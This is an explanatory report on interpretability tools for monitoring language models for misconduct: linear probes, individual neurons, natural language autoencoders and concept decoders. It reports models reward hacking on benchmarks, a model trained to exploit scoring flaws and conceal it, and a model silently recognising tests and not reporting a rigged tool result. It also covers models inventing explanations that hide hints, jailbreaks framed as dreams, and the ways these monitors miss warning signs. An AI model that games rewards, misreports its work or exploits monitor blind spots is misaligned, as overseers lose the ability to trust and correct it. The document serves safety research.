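The features used to explain a probe's alarms can undo the probe's advantage. Suppose the probe catches 90 of 100 harmful transcripts, but the active features look innocent in 30 percent of those. If reviewers dismiss these alarms, only 63 harmful transcripts are still caught. Reviewers would do better to treat the features as leads and read the flagged passage before clearing it.

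### One direction from labelled examples

A monitor can also be readable because people decided in advance what its one number should mean. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind. Goodfire looked for reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks, and found it in 50 to 96 percent of attempts. Typical cases included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

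To find the direction, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and the difference between two averages:

v = average activation with reward hacking − average activation without it

The score for a new activation x is v·x, which takes one multiplication per entry. This is the simplest form of label-aware compression. The vector v also reflects any other differences between the two sets of examples, such as their length.

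Goodfire therefore checked which passages of ordinary internet text activated the direction most strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a system for converting aerial images into street maps and back, which cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage is code, so the direction's activation does not depend only on the style of the training examples.

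That check covers only the highest scores. A monitor's threshold may be much lower, and the texts near it could be less clearly related. The passages also show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating by others. An agent that reads an article about benchmark fraud might activate it, just as reading about deception activated some of the features in Anthropic's training monitor.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking missed by language models monitoring the chain of thought, and generalised well beyond their training data. The probes need little enough compute to run in real time, so a company could pause a training run during a hack, or find and repair the broken tasks that encourage hacking. Using a second language model to judge every transcript would be slow and very expensive. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts.

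Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a single direction to detect harmful requests, using 100 labelled examples per class and choosing the weights to maximise a smooth approximation of AUROC. Across 12 small open models, the average AUROC was 0.982, and the direction detected 79.7 percent of harmful requests at a one percent false-positive rate. It also worked on three other collections of harmful requests and on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. In versions of the models with refusal behaviour removed, AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so the direction doesn't just detect an upcoming refusal.

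Whether those figures are good enough depends on how common the misconduct is. If 500 of 1,000 attempts involve reward hacking, a detector this accurate would catch about 400 of them and raise 5 false alarms. If 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, it would catch about 80 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, given its one percent false alarm rate.

Reviewers also can't tell from a single number which kind of hacking occurred. The examples determine the direction, so forms of misconduct missing from them may score low. For example, a probe trained on general lies missed every denial of hazardous knowledge.

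### The model's own neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Several results from 2026 challenge that view. If they hold up, a monitor could read named neurons without a trained dictionary.

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a small network that reads the residual stream and adds something back to it:

MLP output = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + hₘuₘ

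Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and uᵢ is a fixed direction. The sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it leaves no error because this is how the model computes the output. The residual stream also contains what earlier layers and attention have added, so the sum doesn't describe it completely.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features by looking for circuits, small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a grammar task in which the model has to choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set all others to their average values. The main measure was

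faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) ÷ (full model's score − baseline)

The score is the model's preference for the correct verb, and the baseline is the model's score when every unit is set to its average value. If the full model scores 5, the baseline is 0.5 and the circuit scores 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 0.5) ÷ (5 − 0.5), or 91 percent.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour. SAE circuits needed about as many features. Arora and colleagues also let the SAE circuits include the reconstruction error, an uninterpretable unit that the neuron circuits did not need.

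Two choices made neurons about as sparse as SAE features. The first was to use individual neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output, which add the neurons' contributions together, and these gave circuits about 100 times larger. The second was to use a newer method for estimating each unit's effect. With the method most earlier work had used, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. However, the test involved grammar, which is very different from the misconduct a monitor would look for, and 200 neurons are a lot for a reviewer to read.

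In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a much broader claim, which he calls a working hypothesis. He helped produce the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it. In his account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually started by detecting one thing and then came to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

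In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. This matters for a monitor because a faint warning sign would appear in the weak activations. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) calls the most optimistic version of the hypothesis highly speculative.

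In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. But if a layer computes 4,096 neurons on a token, the remaining 7.8 percent is still about 320 neurons, several times the number of active features in most SAEs.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Using the description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it contains few of the difficult harmless cases that a monitor has to handle. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

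A neuron can also have a consistent effect on the model's output and still be a poor detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to describe, but a monitor that used it to detect password cracking would also flag text about the Bible. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

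In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models directly as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, their descriptions and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

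This method needs neither labelled examples nor an SAE, so a team could use it against a new kind of misconduct as soon as someone thinks of it. When labels exist, a trained classifier will usually be the better choice. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

The main objection to the neuron results is that they may depend on the texts researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, calls for tests on jailbreaks, malicious prompts, nonsense and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Neurons that are easy to read on ordinary web pages may not meet that standard on the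 unusual inputs that worry safety teams.

Information can also be spread over many readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. If a warning sign is equally spread out, a short list of neurons will miss much of it, as a short list of features would.

### Sentences in place of features

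A sentence can express a combination of concepts that no single SAE feature covers. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this flexibility by replacing SAE features with text. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained together. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

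For three Claude models, the text descriptions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the activation's variance, an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. This is similar to the range for the large GPT-4 SAEs, although the figures come from different models and layers. Each description can be up to about 500 tokens long. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows at most 17 bits per token, so a description can carry at most about 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits, and much less in practice because most words in a sentence are partly predictable. As with an SAE, training for reconstruction does not specifically reward including a warning sign that accounts for little variance.

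Even so, the descriptions have revealed things that SAE features missed. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented research paper, and had learned to hide that it was exploiting them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without access to the model's training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAEs had a feature for adding chocolate to recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

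The choice of layer also mattered here. The output of an autoencoder applied to a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring flaws, while the output of one applied two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the flaws behind them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 percent), which they treat as the approximate noise level. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent, so the weakest of the ten results may be noise.

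Sampling so few tokens also misses brief signals. If one percent of a response's tokens show awareness of being tested, a random sample of 50 includes at least one only 39 percent of the time. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because it sampled so few tokens. Descriptions of tokens right next to the model's open statement also didn't mention a test.

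The biggest weakness is that much of the generated text is false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about a passage's theme were plausible 64 percent of the time, claims about people or other named things 28 percent, and claims about details 24 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting claims more when they recur over several tokens. Recurring claims are in fact more likely to be true.

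These rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. A monitor depends on claims about what the model is thinking, which no one can check that way. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, gives this as the reason for training the reconstructor. A description good enough to rebuild the activation should contain the same information.

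The forum post shows that this test can fail badly. Before the joint training, both networks are trained on Claude's summaries of what a model might be thinking. The post describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on normal summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after practice | 61% | 33% |
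| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after practice | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of the claims in its descriptions were implausible. Training for reconstruction also made the first one's descriptions less truthful. A few true statements probably account for most of the reconstruction quality. The last paragraph of a description usually quotes the token in question, and an autoencoder trained on those paragraphs alone still reached 67 percent.

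False claims may also help the reconstructor if they vary with the input in a regular way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But a false claim is still false after translation, and the reconstructor can still use it, so these tests don't rule out the problem. The Qwen experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Its normal autoencoder was also far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, so larger models may behave better.

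Other tools can confirm a description's claims. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph of its features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, which the researchers took to mean that the model noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A reviewer who saw only the word "deception" might have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

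Natural language autoencoders are too slow to monitor everything. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so a 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a single transcript of roughly 10,000 tokens the practical limit. They also note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, whereas a linear probe's score can be divided exactly among the parts of the activation. The method is therefore better suited to investigating flagged transcripts than to deciding which ones to flag.

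### Concepts that a decoder can question

In the two-step design, the probe can act on information that the explanation lacks. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by making the answer depend on the concepts alone. An encoder reads the activation of Llama 3.1 8B at each token and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, another copy of Llama with some added weights, receives only those concepts and a plain-English question, such as whether the assistant is using a shortcut. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

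The concepts are learned differently from an SAE's features. The encoder and decoder are trained together to predict the text that follows a passage, so a concept is worth keeping if it helps with prediction, even if it explains little variance. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

This training had left out assumptions about a user's age and gender, but the decoder was about as accurate on them as a similar decoder that read the full activation. It did poorly when the researchers replaced the jointly trained encoder with an SAE. In this case, describing each token with 16 concepts reduced accuracy only slightly, provided that the encoder was trained for the purpose.

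The 16-concept limit did reduce accuracy on some harder questions. Huang and colleagues collected successful jailbreaks and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. On prompts that present the harmful request as part of a dream, the 16-concept decoder detected the danger in 50 percent of cases, compared with less than 30 percent for every other method. On another type of jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the activation contained evidence that was missing from the 16 concepts. The researchers used the most successful of three phrasings of the question for each method and jailbreak, so a monitor with one fixed question would probably do worse.

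Llama also received "top-secret" hints to questions about very large prime numbers. When asked how it had found the answer, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder was best at revealing the hint without the 16-concept limit. With the limit, it began to succeed only after the longest training run tested, on 72 million tokens.

A person can look up the concepts behind a surprising answer, but the descriptions of those concepts are often indirect. In one example, Llama assumed that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder is itself a language model, and a person can't tell from the list of concepts which ones it relied on.

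Huang and colleagues tried this kind of check on Llama's tendency to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, and its answers mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates, which provides causal evidence too.

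A second check, on why Llama refuses harmful requests, is less convincing. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts. Counting how often the concept is active on harmless prompts would test the explanation, as would suppressing it to see whether Llama still refuses.
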